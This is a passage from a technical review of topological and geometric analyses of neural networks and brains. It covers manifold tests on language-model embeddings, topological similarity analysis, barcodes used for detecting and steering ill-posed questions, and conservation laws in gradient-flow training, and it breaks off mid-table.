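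The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. These are only about 0.1% of the tokens, but a manifold must look flat close up at every point, so one genuine exception is enough to rule it out. Without correction for multiple tests, the threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 rejections by chance in a vocabulary of 50,000, but Robinson and colleagues say they accounted for this. The smallest p-value for GPT-2, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, would be significant even after multiplying by the number of tokens.

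The estimated dimension also varied widely from token to token, whereas a manifold in one piece has the same dimension everywhere. Earlier work they cite found tokens with no close neighbours, which suggests the vocabulary is not in one piece. But a smooth manifold that curves very sharply could also fail the test.

The result shows that one can't assume a language model's vectors lie on a manifold. It doesn't show that the weekdays are discrete, because no weekday name appears among the rejected tokens and the test covers only embeddings, not the later layers where researchers study the ring.

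### Variables that are continuous in the world

Weekdays are an unusually hard case for a continuous representation, because the language has only seven names for them. The simulated car in Wurgaft's experiments, by contrast, passes through intermediate positions as it moves, so ordinary video frames supply vectors between any two distant points on the curve.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested a similar case in models that process both images and text, using sequences of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing man to a lying one. The images in between gave intermediate representations, such as orange or a leaning man. Training on language could instead have forced the images into separate categories that match words.

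A variable's separate values can also be close enough together to behave almost like a continuum. The number of characters in a line is always a whole number, but Gurnee and colleagues could accurately reconstruct the vectors for 150 counts by interpolating between neighbouring features.

Most of these examples are open curves, so they don't test for a continuous loop. Hue would be a better test because it is cyclic and continuous. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama form a curved surface with hue running around it, but Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work.

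### One loop or seven components?

If the weekday ring is continuous, its Betti numbers are (1, 1, 0), for one connected piece with one loop. If it consists of seven separate states, each a cluster with no holes, its Betti numbers are (7, 0, 0).

Both a continuum and seven separate states can produce a long loop bar, but their component bars differ. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days join at a scale of 0.87, which creates a loop. Days two apart join at 1.56, but this doesn't fill the loop, because any triangle that surrounds the centre has two corners three days apart. Those corners join at 1.95, so the loop bar runs from 0.87 to 1.95. A densely sampled circle has a loop bar from nearly 0 to about 1.73. For the seven days, six component bars last until 0.87, while for the dense circle all but one end almost at once.

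Even the component bars depend on how researchers prepare the data. In the natural text, the clusters overlapped until Gupta and colleagues removed the shifts that all the days shared. The clusters were then distinct, but a few stray vectors could still connect them in a barcode unless researchers discarded sparse regions.

The uncertainty experiment suggests that the shape could also be a star, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). Its seven spokes would meet at the centre if increasing uncertainty moved the vectors all the way there. This is speculative, because the reported averages stop short of the centre.

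The evidence favours seven separate components for Llama's vectors at the name of a weekday. The days still have a circular order, which matters for steering, but this order comes from the distances between the clusters. The Betti numbers (7, 0, 0) would be the same if the days were in any other order.

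## Can topological summaries tell representational states apart?

The debate over the weekday ring is about which shape a representation has. Researchers can also compute a summary of the activity without settling its shape, and measure how often the summary identifies the right brain area, task or type of prompt. Topological summaries often do about as well as geometric ones, but many of the successful topological summaries reflect distances or locations more than holes.

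### Comparing distances between stimuli

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by the distances between their responses to the same stimuli. Suppose a brain area responds to pictures of a cat, a dog and a house, and its activity vectors are these distances apart:

| | Cat | Dog | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| House | 8 | 9 | 0 |

If another person's brain area gives distances of 2, 9 and 8 for the same three pairs, the two tables are similar, so the areas seem to represent the pictures in a similar way. The method doesn't require matching one person's neurons to the other's, and it can also compare a brain area with a layer of an artificial network.

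Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose a topological version. They argue that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, and that once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, moving them farther apart adds little. They therefore choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replace each distance d with

- 0 if d ≤ l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u,
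- 1 if d ≥ u.

With l = 3 and u = 7, both people's distances become 0, 1 and 1, so the two tables are identical. A distance of 5 would become 0.5. If l and u are close together, the new table records little more than which stimuli are neighbours. If l is zero and u is the largest distance, the new table keeps all the geometric information.

This method keeps track of which stimulus is which instead of counting holes. If the cat were close to the house instead of to the dog, the transformed distances would be 1, 0 and 1. The table would be different, although both cases have one close pair, one separate point and the same Betti numbers.

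Lin and Kriegeskorte also measure the shortest path between stimuli through a graph that links neighbouring stimuli. They tested this measure on 40 artificial stimuli arranged along a figure of eight. In one version the curve crosses itself and has two loops, and in another it narrowly misses itself and has one loop. Ordinary distances hardly differed between these versions, but they changed a lot when the researchers bent the figure. Path lengths clearly distinguished the two versions, because a crossing gives many pairs of stimuli a shorter route.

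### Identifying brain areas and network layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on brains using functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. The recordings came from 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. For each person, the researchers tried to identify eight visual areas by comparing each area's table with averages from the other 23 people. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

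They tried thresholds ranging from mostly geometric to mostly topological. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ends of this range (p = 0.434). Settings that registered only very close neighbours did worse. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, but many others did about as well.

To test artificial networks, the researchers trained the same nine-layer image classifier ten times from different random starting weights, then tried to identify each copy's layers using the other nine copies. With little noise in the distances, the geometric and topological settings again performed similarly. With more noise, the geometric settings did better, the opposite of what one would expect if discarding exact distances protected against noise.

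Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological descriptions shouldn't generally replace geometric ones, but they find it informative that the topological version can match the geometric one with much less information. This suggests that knowing which stimuli are neighbours is often enough to identify an area or layer. It doesn't show that the number of holes would be enough, because the method never uses it.

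### Adding persistent homology

*The topology of representational geometry* (2025) describes a method that does use holes, by computing a barcode from each table of distances. In its motivating example, the researchers simulated 1,000 points on a torus, then flattened the torus into a ring-shaped band. The distance tables for the two shapes had a rank correlation of 0.986, so RSA would treat the shapes as nearly the same, even though a torus has two independent loops and the band has one.

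To compare two systems, the method repeatedly draws random samples of the stimuli and computes a barcode for each system from every sample. A permutation test then checks whether the barcodes differ more between the systems than they would by chance.

The researchers applied this to inferior temporal cortex responses to 92 pictures. This visual area responds to objects, and an earlier RSA study of the same data had found that humans and monkeys represent the pictures similarly. The human and monkey barcodes differed significantly, for both separate pieces and loops (p < 0.001). But the human data were fMRI recordings averaged over four people, and the monkey data came from electrodes in two animals, so the difference could come from the recording methods rather than the species.

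In a second test, researchers used fMRI recordings from 55 people watching films and found different loops in three groups of visual areas. The way they selected loops weakens this result. They computed 20 distance tables, averaging about 276 loops each, and kept only loops that passed a 10% significance threshold. About 0.1 loops per table passed, which is no more than chance might produce. They then compared the areas using the tables with the longest surviving loops.

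Neither test measures how often a barcode would identify the right species or brain area in new data. Two groups can differ significantly on average and still overlap too much for reliable identification.

### Brain states and functional connectivity

Another approach treats brain regions as the points and studies functional connectivity, or how the regions' signals vary together. In *Higher-order connectomics of human brain function reveals local topological signatures*, Santoro, Battiston and colleagues (2024) analysed fMRI recordings of 100 unrelated people at rest and during seven tasks, including gambling, language and working memory.

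They divided each brain into 119 regions and standardized each region's signal. At each moment, they multiplied the signals of every pair and every triple of regions, and standardized the products. They gave each product a positive sign if all its signals were on the same side of their averages, and a negative sign otherwise. They used the values for pairs as the weights of edges and the values for triples as the weights of triangles.

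In an ordinary filtration, a triangle can't enter before its edges. Some triples of regions, however, were more strongly coordinated than their pairs, so their triangles would have entered before their edges. Santoro and colleagues call these "violating triangles" and use them as evidence of coordination that pairs of regions don't explain.

They first tried to distinguish the tasks using whole-brain summaries, such as the fraction of violating triangles. These summaries were similar in every task, and no comparison was significant (all p > 0.1).

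Local measures worked better. One recorded which triangles were violating, and the other how much each connection contributed to loops. The researchers grouped moments with similar patterns and compared the groups with the periods of rest and of each task. Groups based on either local measure matched these periods better than groups based on the original signals or the products of pairs.

The local measures are tied to specific brain regions, so they aren't topological invariants in the way Betti numbers are. If two tasks produced the same pattern of triangles in different parts of the brain, the global summaries would be the same but the local measures would differ. The tasks therefore seem to differ mainly in where coordination occurs.

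Santoro and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tried to recognize individuals across two resting scans. With connections from the whole brain, the topological and simpler methods performed almost equally well. When they used only the connections of one functional network at a time, such as the visual network, the violating triangles did best for nearly every network. Other statistical measures of group coordination did slightly better than the triangles when applied to the entire scan. The researchers tested whether their results were stable by repeatedly drawing 80 of the 100 people, but this isn't a replication in a new group.

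### Following barcodes through training and layers

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) computed barcodes while fine-tuning four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same 750 prompts and recorded its activity vector at each prompt's last token.

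The loop bars changed most early in training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was more concentrated in the first third of training than it would be with the checkpoints in random order. In Gemma-3-1B, the bars changed fastest at about step 20 in every run.

The cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points also showed this early burst of change. These simpler measures then settled, while the loop bars kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the barcodes detect continuing reorganization that the simpler measures miss. But individual vectors can keep moving without changing the cloud's centre or spread, and this could change many short loop bars without creating or removing any important hole. A better comparison would be the average distance each vector moves between checkpoints.

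The barcodes were less useful for identifying the training data. The three kinds of training were almost indistinguishable during the initial burst (p = 0.92) and separated mainly towards the end. Even then, they had changed the barcodes in similar directions, and training on harmless answers generally had the largest effect. The changes also depended on the starting model. A measure of how evenly the component bars share their total length fell in the three models without earlier instruction training but rose in the one with it.

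*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) instead follows topological features from one layer to the next. It uses zigzag persistence, with an intermediate step between layers, and reports the layers where each feature begins and ends. This describes how a representation changes within a model but doesn't by itself assign the representation to a category.

Some barcode features also measure little more than the amount of data. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) computes barcodes from models' written reasoning on competition mathematics problems and includes the number of component bars among its features. This number equals the number of distinct points, so a longer piece of reasoning that supplies more points will have more component bars, whatever its shape.

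### Detecting ill-posed questions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, used barcodes to detect ill-posed questions, such as ones that are ambiguous or lack necessary information. For example, "When did India conduct the nuclear test at Pokhran?" doesn't specify which test. They treated one layer's token vectors for a single question as a point cloud, so each cloud describes one prompt rather than the model's responses to many.

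They summarized each barcode with seven numbers, three for components and four for loops, and trained a simple classifier on them. They tested eight models on two data sets. AmbigQA has two categories, clear and ambiguous, and CLAMBER has nine, one for clear questions and eight for different problems. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the eight models. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and then averages over the categories, and a perfect score is 100.

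| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Components and loops (seven numbers) | 78.60 | 39.44 |
| Components only (three numbers) | 78.63 | 36.51 |
| Loops only (four numbers) | 66.71 | 25.33 |
| Activity of seven selected neurons | 75.51 | 36.64 |
| Asking the model, with a few examples | 54.06 | 35.81 |

The barcode features had the highest averages but were not the best for every model. The seven neurons did better on AmbigQA for three of the eight models, including both Ministral models. On CLAMBER, asking the model worked better for both Gemma models.

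Loops added nothing on AmbigQA, and the component bars summarize distances. Two components merge when the shortest link between them appears, so the bar lengths equal the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. For example, points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line have component bars of length 1, 2 and 4. The average bar length on AmbigQA is therefore a typical distance between nearby tokens.

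Jiang and colleagues don't compare their features with the average distance between tokens or the length of the prompt. Prompt length is a plausible alternative explanation because AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clarified versions, which are usually longer. One of the three component features is the five longest bars' share of the total bar length. If all the bars were equally long, this share would be 5/8 (about 63%) for a 9-token question and 5/20 (25%) for a 21-token question. The classifier could therefore use this feature to estimate prompt length.

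The CLAMBER results also fit this explanation. In all eight models, the classifier identified every question in one category. These questions come with examples that create a contradiction, which probably makes the prompts much longer. The classifier recognized only 27% to 33% of the clear questions. Loops improved the average score by about 3 points, but they are also more likely to form in longer prompts. Comparing these results with a classifier trained on length alone would show how much the barcodes add.

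### A useful feature or a kind of state?

Even if the barcodes add information beyond length, the classifier doesn't divide questions into topological kinds. One can prove that a closed surface with two handles differs topologically from one with a single handle without using labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, learns from thousands of labelled questions, separately for each model, and uses whichever layer works best. It mislabels about a quarter of the clear questions in AmbigQA. Its inputs also include the average bar length, which isn't a topological invariant.

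Their theoretical argument comes closer to classifying questions into kinds. They assume that a clear question gives a compact cloud of points, that a question with several distinct meanings gives separate groups of points, and that some other ambiguous questions give a loop. From this they prove that two barcode features separate clear from ambiguous questions as long as the model distorts the distances only slightly. But the points are the tokens of the question, not its possible meanings, so it isn't obvious that an ambiguous question should produce one group per meaning. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that it does, since features related to length could produce similar scores.

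### Steering with topological features

Jiang and colleagues also used the barcodes to steer models towards asking for clarification. For each new question, they found training questions with similar barcode features. They took the model's average activity on those where it had acknowledged the problem, subtracted its average activity on those it had answered directly, and added a multiple of the difference to its activity on the new question.

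They tested this on two models, using questions whose unsteered answers another model had judged unacceptable. Steering gave acceptable responses to 55.6% of AmbigQA questions and 46.7% of CLAMBER questions, compared with 22.3% and 32.6% for the baseline. The results varied considerably between runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on AmbigQA, the average was 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points.

The baseline used one direction for all questions and changed only seven neurons, while the topological method used a new direction for each question and could change every neuron. Either difference could explain the improvement. A fairer test would keep the rest of the method the same but choose the training questions at random or by the similarity of their average activity. The test also doesn't show how often steering makes a model ask for clarification of a clear question.

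*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) uses component bars to choose which examples to average into a steering direction. But in five of six models, this direction separated two classes of prompts only slightly better than the ordinary difference between the two classes' averages.

Topology can also help choose which layers to steer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, start with about 700 pairs of prompts that contrast a desired behaviour with its opposite. In each layer, they subtract the activity vector for one prompt in each pair from the vector for the other, which gives a cloud of differences. The average of this cloud is the steering direction. They choose the layers where the component bars have the greatest total length, which means the differences are widely spread.

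They compared this with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours layers where the two behaviours are easy to separate and the differences point in similar directions. They tested both methods on five models and six personality traits, steering one, two or three layers, and scored each method by the probability that the model gave the desired answer. When they steered all the chosen layers at once, the standard topological method scored higher than LayerNavigator in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and layer count, lower in seven and the same in one.

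A second version, which first rescales every difference to the same length, did better than LayerNavigator in ten combinations, worse in four and equally well in one. Most of its advantage came from Qwen2.5-3B, where steering at three layers raised the score to 79.7%, compared with 66.2% for LayerNavigator. For the other four models, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 2.3 points.

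Nguyen and colleagues argue that their method works because it captures how much the differences vary in both size and direction, but the more successful version ignores size. They also emphasize that the total bar length stays the same when every difference shifts by the same amount, and doubles when every difference doubles. The average distance between the points also has both properties, so neither is a reason to prefer a barcode to that simpler statistic.

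## What is conserved while a network learns?

The barcodes that Malhotra and colleagues followed kept changing as their language models trained. But in an idealised version of training, some combinations of a network's weights keep their initial values, whatever the data.

### The simplest conservation law

Consider a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron multiplies the input x by a weight v, and the output multiplies the result by a weight u, so the network computes f(x) = uvx. The loss, which measures the network's error, depends on the weights only through their product uv. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to uv, then by the chain rule the slope is gv with respect to u and gu with respect to v.

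Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight moves against its own slope:

du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu.

The rate of change of u² − v² is therefore 2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0. The two terms cancel whatever g is, so u² − v² stays constant for any data and any smooth loss.

Suppose the network must learn f(x) = 2x. If it starts with u = 2 and v = −1, then u² − v² is 3, and training ends at u = 2 and v = 1. If it starts with u = 1 and v = −2, then u² − v² is −3, and training ends at u = −1 and v = −2. Both networks now compute 2x, but the first changed the sign of v and the second changed the sign of u. In the second network, v could not change sign because v² = u² + 3 keeps it from reaching zero.

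Real training takes finite steps. A step of size η changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu, which multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². With u = 2, v = 1, η = 0.1 and g = 1, the weights become 1.9 and 0.8, and u² − v² falls from 3 to 2.97. Halving the step size cuts the error per step to a quarter, but training then needs twice as many steps to get as far, so the total error roughly halves.

### Three common symmetries

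The law comes from a symmetry of the loss. Doubling u and halving v leaves uv, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient has no component along a direction in which the loss is constant, so gradient flow never moves the weights in that direction. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived conservation laws from three symmetries found in many networks.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change that leaves the loss the same | Conserved quantity |
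|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Weights just before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Adding the same number to all the weights from one input | Their sum |
| Scale | Weights just before batch normalization, which standardizes a neuron's input across a batch of examples | Multiplying all the neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number | The sum of their squares |
| Rescale | Weights into and out of a ReLU neuron | Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing ones by it | The sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights |

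The incoming weights in the last two rows include the neuron's bias, the constant that it adds to its input.

A two-layer linear network, with weights W₁ into the hidden layer and W₂ out of it, has more symmetries. Any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged as long as W₂ is adjusted to undo it. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) shows that every entry of the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ therefore stays constant during gradient flow. The diagonal entries are the rescale laws for single neurons, and each off-diagonal entry involves a pair of neurons.

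*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) gives a method for counting a network's independent conservation laws. For linear and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the known laws turned out to be complete, meaning every other conserved quantity is a function of them.

### What ordinary training does to the laws

Finite steps break the scale law by lengthening the weight vector. The gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step adds η²|g|² to its squared length, where g is now the gradient for those weights. Many researchers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The two effects eventually balance, and the weights then turn around the origin at a steady rate. If we ignore the noise from random batches, Kunin and colleagues' formula gives a turn of about √(2ηλ) radians per step, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.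 That is about 0.26 degrees for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001.

Kunin and colleagues derived similar formulas for the other two symmetries and tested all three on the image network VGG16. They trained it for 100 passes through the data with a step size of 0.1, and the predictions matched the measured values almost perfectly. In the version with batch normalization, the formulas describe 12,751 combinations of weights. That is few compared with the network's millions of weights, but the formulas apply without simplifying the architecture.

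Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that if only weight decay is added to gradient flow, each law still holds for the weights multiplied by a factor that undoes the decay. In the network uvx, weight decay makes u² − v² shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the initial difference between the two layers gradually disappears.

Changing the optimiser disrupts the conservation laws more. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version in which all weights move at the same speed, each in the direction that reduces the loss. This version conserves |u| − |v| in the network uvx. For larger two-layer linear networks and for attention layers, they found no conservation laws in their numerical calculations. We therefore can't assume that a network trained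 with Adam has conserved any of the quantities in the table.

### Four symmetries but three laws

In physics, Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. For example, angular momentum is conserved when the laws of motion are the same in every direction. The analogy with training is imperfect, partly because a force determines an object's acceleration, whereas in gradient flow the gradient determines the velocity of the weights. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, add that the learning rule need not share the symmetry of the loss. They trained two copies of an image network with batch normalization, one with rescaled initial weights. Both started with the same loss, but their losses differed during training.

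*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) uses a small example to show that the number of symmetries and the number of conservation laws can differ. The network computes f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V are 2 × 2 matrices. Multiplying U by any invertible matrix S, and V by the transposed inverse of S, leaves the output unchanged. Since S has four entries, there are four independent symmetries. One stretches the first hidden axis, another the second, a third stretches one diagonal while shrinking the other, and the fourth rotates the hidden layer.

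Let u₁ and u₂ be the columns of U, and v₁ and v₂ the columns of V. The complete set of conservation laws has only three members:

|u₁|² − |v₁|², u₁·u₂ − v₁·v₂ and |u₂|² − |v₂|².

The three stretches correspond to these laws, and the rotation adds nothing.

Not every symmetry gives a conserved quantity. A symmetry provides, at every point, a direction in which the loss is constant. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that every conservation law comes from a symmetry, but that a symmetry corresponds to a law only if its directions are, at least locally, the gradient of some function. In the network uvx, the stretching direction is (u, −v), which is the gradient of ½(u² − v²), so this quantity is conserved. A rotation of the plane moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), anticlockwise around the origin. No function has that gradient, because it would have to increase all the way around a circle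 and still return to its starting value.

Because there are fewer conserved quantities than symmetry directions, the conservation laws and the final function don't fully determine the final weights. The example network has eight weights. The final function fixes four numbers, the entries of UVᵀ, and the conservation laws fix three more. The remaining degree of freedom depends on the path that training takes, so two runs from the same initial weights could learn the same function from different data and end with different weights. The gap is wider in larger networks. For a linear network with h hidden neurons and at least as many inputs or outputs, Zhao and colleagues count h² independent symmetry directions but only h(h + 1)/2 conserved quantities. A network with 100 hidden neurons therefore has 10,000 symmetry directions and 5,050 conserved quantities.

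Rotations still constrain training. Zhao and colleagues show that, for every pair of hidden neurons, the rotation of the incoming weights and the rotation of the outgoing weights must cancel, just as the angular momenta of two spinning objects can add up to zero. This limits how the weights can move at each moment, but it doesn't give a quantity that stays constant during training.

### Attention layers

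An attention head multiplies each token's activity vector by a matrix Q to form a query and by a matrix K to form a key. One token's attention to another depends on the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key, so Q and K affect the output only through QKᵀ. They act like the two layers of a linear network, and gradient flow conserves every entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK. The head's other two matrices are V, which extracts the information to pass on, and O, which writes it into the residual stream. They follow the same rule, so VᵀV − OᵀO is also constant.

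Marcotte and colleagues found all the conservation laws for a single attention layer but left open whether the known laws were complete for layers with several heads. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that they are, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QKᵀ. Their proof also covers grouped-query attention, where several query matrices share one key matrix to save memory. In its conservation laws, the sum of QᵀQ over the group replaces the single QᵀQ.

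These laws constrain the weights only slightly. In a model whose activity vectors have 512 numbers, a head whose queries and keys have 64 numbers has 131,072 weights. QᵀQ − KᵀK is a symmetric 64 × 64 matrix with 2,080 independent entries, so the head's two pairs of matrices together give 4,160 laws. These remove about 3% of the head's degrees of freedom.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that the skip connection, by which a block adds its output to the residual stream, doesn't change the block's conservation laws. Nguyen and Montúfar also tracked the conserved quantities in a language model trained with small random batches and a constant step size. The quantities stayed approximately constant while the loss fell, but for some blocks of weights the drift grew during long training.

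### Laws that depend on the data

All the laws so far hold for every data set. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) asked whether symmetric data can produce additional ones. Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Each training example also appears with its inputs shifted cyclically by one and two places, with the same target.

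With squared error, the symmetry makes the target push all three weights equally, while the differences between the weights shrink at a common rate. The ratio

(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

therefore stays constant. For the weights 6, 4 and −1 it is 2/12. If training halves the differences and raises the average from 3 to 10, the weights become 11.5, 10.5 and 8, and the ratio is 1/6 as before. In an experiment with four random examples and their shifted versions, the ratio stayed constant almost to the precision of the computer. Without the shifted versions it changed by several orders of magnitude more.

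Whether symmetries in the data add conservation laws depends on the loss. For this model, squared error depends on the data only through averages of products of pairs, and averaging over the shifts makes many of them equal. Losses such as the logistic loss, which is common in classification, also depend on higher powers. Gallev and colleagues prove that for such losses a finite group of data symmetries adds no new laws, except in special cases where the network already has the symmetry. The extra laws therefore seem confined to particular combinations of data, loss and architecture.

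### When training can't reach the answer

Conserved quantities confine the weights to a set. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) calculated this set's Betti numbers, which describe its topology, for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

For each hidden neuron, let c be the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If c is positive, the incoming weights can never all be zero, so they always point in some direction. With d inputs, the possible directions form a sphere of dimension d − 1. If c is negative, the same holds for the outgoing weights, and with e outputs their directions form a sphere of dimension e − 1. The other weights of the neuron can take any value, so they add no holes. For a network with m neurons of positive c and n neurons of negative c, the Betti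 numbers are the coefficients of the polynomial

(1 + x^(d−1))^m (1 + x^(e−1))^n.

For a network with two inputs, one output and two hidden neurons with positive c, the Poincaré polynomial is (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x². Its coefficients give the Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) of the set of weights that satisfy the conservation laws. A torus has the same Betti numbers, but the network's activity need not form a torus.

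The important case for training is a network with a single output. Each neuron then has one outgoing weight. If c is negative, the square of that weight is at least |c|, so the weight can't pass through zero and change sign. Each such neuron splits the set in two, so n of them split it into 2ⁿ separate pieces, and gradient flow can't cross between them.

Many of these pieces are equivalent, because renumbering the hidden neurons doesn't change what the network computes. Only the number of positive signs matters, which leaves n + 1 different cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 pieces but only 11 cases.

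Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the obstruction by training a network with two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. The network needs at least one negative outgoing weight to do this. When both outgoing weights started positive and both neurons had c = −0.1, neither weight could change sign, and the network learned a poor approximation. When they set c to +0.1 for one neuron, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the target. With a step size of 0.01, c changed by less than 1%.

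They also trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast cancer data, using 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss was lower when more neurons had positive c. The number of these neurons mattered, not their share of the total.

In practice the obstruction should be rare. With many inputs, standard initialisation makes a neuron's incoming weights together larger than its single outgoing weight, and a wide network has more neurons than it needs. Large steps, Adam and weight decay also let the weights leave the set. The calculation applies only to networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks two neurons can share a weight, so their constraints are no longer independent.

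### Can neurons merge?

We can treat each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio, Chuang and Ziyin prove that training preserves the topology of this set of points if the step size is below a threshold, 1/K.

For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. If the network uvx is trained on the single input x = 1 with target 2 and loss ½(uv − 2)², the curvature at a solution is u² + v². At u = 2 and v = 1, the curvature is 5, so the threshold is 0.2. At the balanced solution, where both weights are √2, the curvature is 4 and the threshold is 0.25. The conserved quantity u² − v² therefore affects the curvature at the end of training. Zhao and colleagues found such a relationship in larger networks,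 and report that the conserved quantities also affect how fast training converges.

The proof relies on the fact that swapping two neurons leaves the loss unchanged. Neurons with identical weights must therefore receive identical updates, and neurons with similar weights receive similar ones. If two neurons are a distance r apart, their updates differ by at most ηKr, and after one step their distance lies between

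(1 − ηK)r and (1 + ηK)r.

If ηK is less than 1, the lower limit is positive, so distinct neurons stay distinct and the step acts on the set of neurons as a homeomorphism. If ηK is 1 or more, the lower limit no longer rules out a distance of zero, so neurons can merge. They can never split, because the upper limit keeps a distance of zero at zero. Large steps can therefore only simplify the set, by reducing the number of distinct neurons.

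Ordinary training often goes past this threshold. In a valley with curvature K, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηK. A step of size 1/K lands on the bottom, a larger one overshoots, and one above 2/K ends farther from the bottom than it started. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that during gradient descent the curvature tends to rise until it is about 2/η, which they called the edge of stability. With a step size of 0.02, the topological guarantee ends at a curvature of 50, and the edge of stability is at 100. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that training has two phases, with the network first learning under topological constraints and later simplifying.

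They tested this by training a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, initially placed on a sphere, on MNIST digits. With gradient descent, the Betti numbers stayed at (1, 0, 1) for a step size of 0.02 but changed for a step size of 0.5. With Adam at a step size of 0.00001, they stayed the same at first but changed after the curvature had risen. The networks all classified well, so the small steps had not left the weights near their starting values.

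Smaller networks, whose neurons the researchers could plot directly, gave similar results. In some of these tests the "small" and "large" step sizes were close together, such as 0.0008 and 0.0009, because slightly smaller steps hardly moved the neurons and slightly larger ones made training diverge.

The theorem guarantees much less for a real network than for a continuous sheet of neurons. A thousand distinct neurons are isolated points with no topology beyond their number, so the theorem ensures only that distinct neurons stay distinct. It doesn't guarantee that the sphere the researchers measured will persist, because that sphere exists only once points within a quarter of the cloud's diameter of each other are joined. If ηK is 0.5, the distance between two neurons can halve at every step and fall to about a millionth of its original value in 20 steps, so a measured Betti number could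 change long before any neurons merge. The experiments suggest that the threshold is still a useful guide, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

The shape formed by the neurons is also different from the shape formed by their activity. Suppose each neuron in a layer has incoming weights (cos φ, sin φ), with the angles φ spread around a circle. If the inputs are (s, 0), with s varying over an interval, each neuron's activity before any activation function is s cos φ. The layer's activity vectors then form a line segment, even though the neurons' weights form a ring.

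### From weights to representations

Each conserved quantity of a trained network carries some information about how training began. It has the same value whatever input the network receives, so it can't distinguish the network's response to "Monday" from its response to "Tuesday". It also doesn't identify what the network has learned. For example, u = 2 and v = 1 give the function 2x, while u = 2 and v = −1 give −2x, but u² − v² is 3 in both cases.

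The initial weights can nevertheless affect the representation that a network learns. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, studied this in two-layer linear networks. Researchers call training "lazy" if the network learns its task while its internal representations hardly change, and "rich" if the representations adapt to the task. Small initial weights usually favour rich training, but the balance between the layers matters as well. Dominé and colleagues assume that at the start

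W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where λ is now a measure of balance instead of weight decay, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is positive the outgoing weights are stronger, and if it is negative the incoming weights are. By the conservation law for linear networks, λ stays the same throughout training. The condition is less artificial than it looks, because a common way of choosing random initial weights approximately satisfies it in very wide networks.

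A small example shows how λ affects the representation. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs learns to multiply its first input by 4 and its second by 1. The first layer scales each input by a factor a, and the second layer scales the result by a factor b. After training, ab must equal 4 for the first input and 1 for the second, while b² − a² must equal λ for both. These equations determine a and b. If the inputs form a ring of radius 1, the hidden activity vectors form an ellipse whose half-axes are the two values of a.

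| λ | Half-axes of the hidden ellipse | Factors applied by the second layer |
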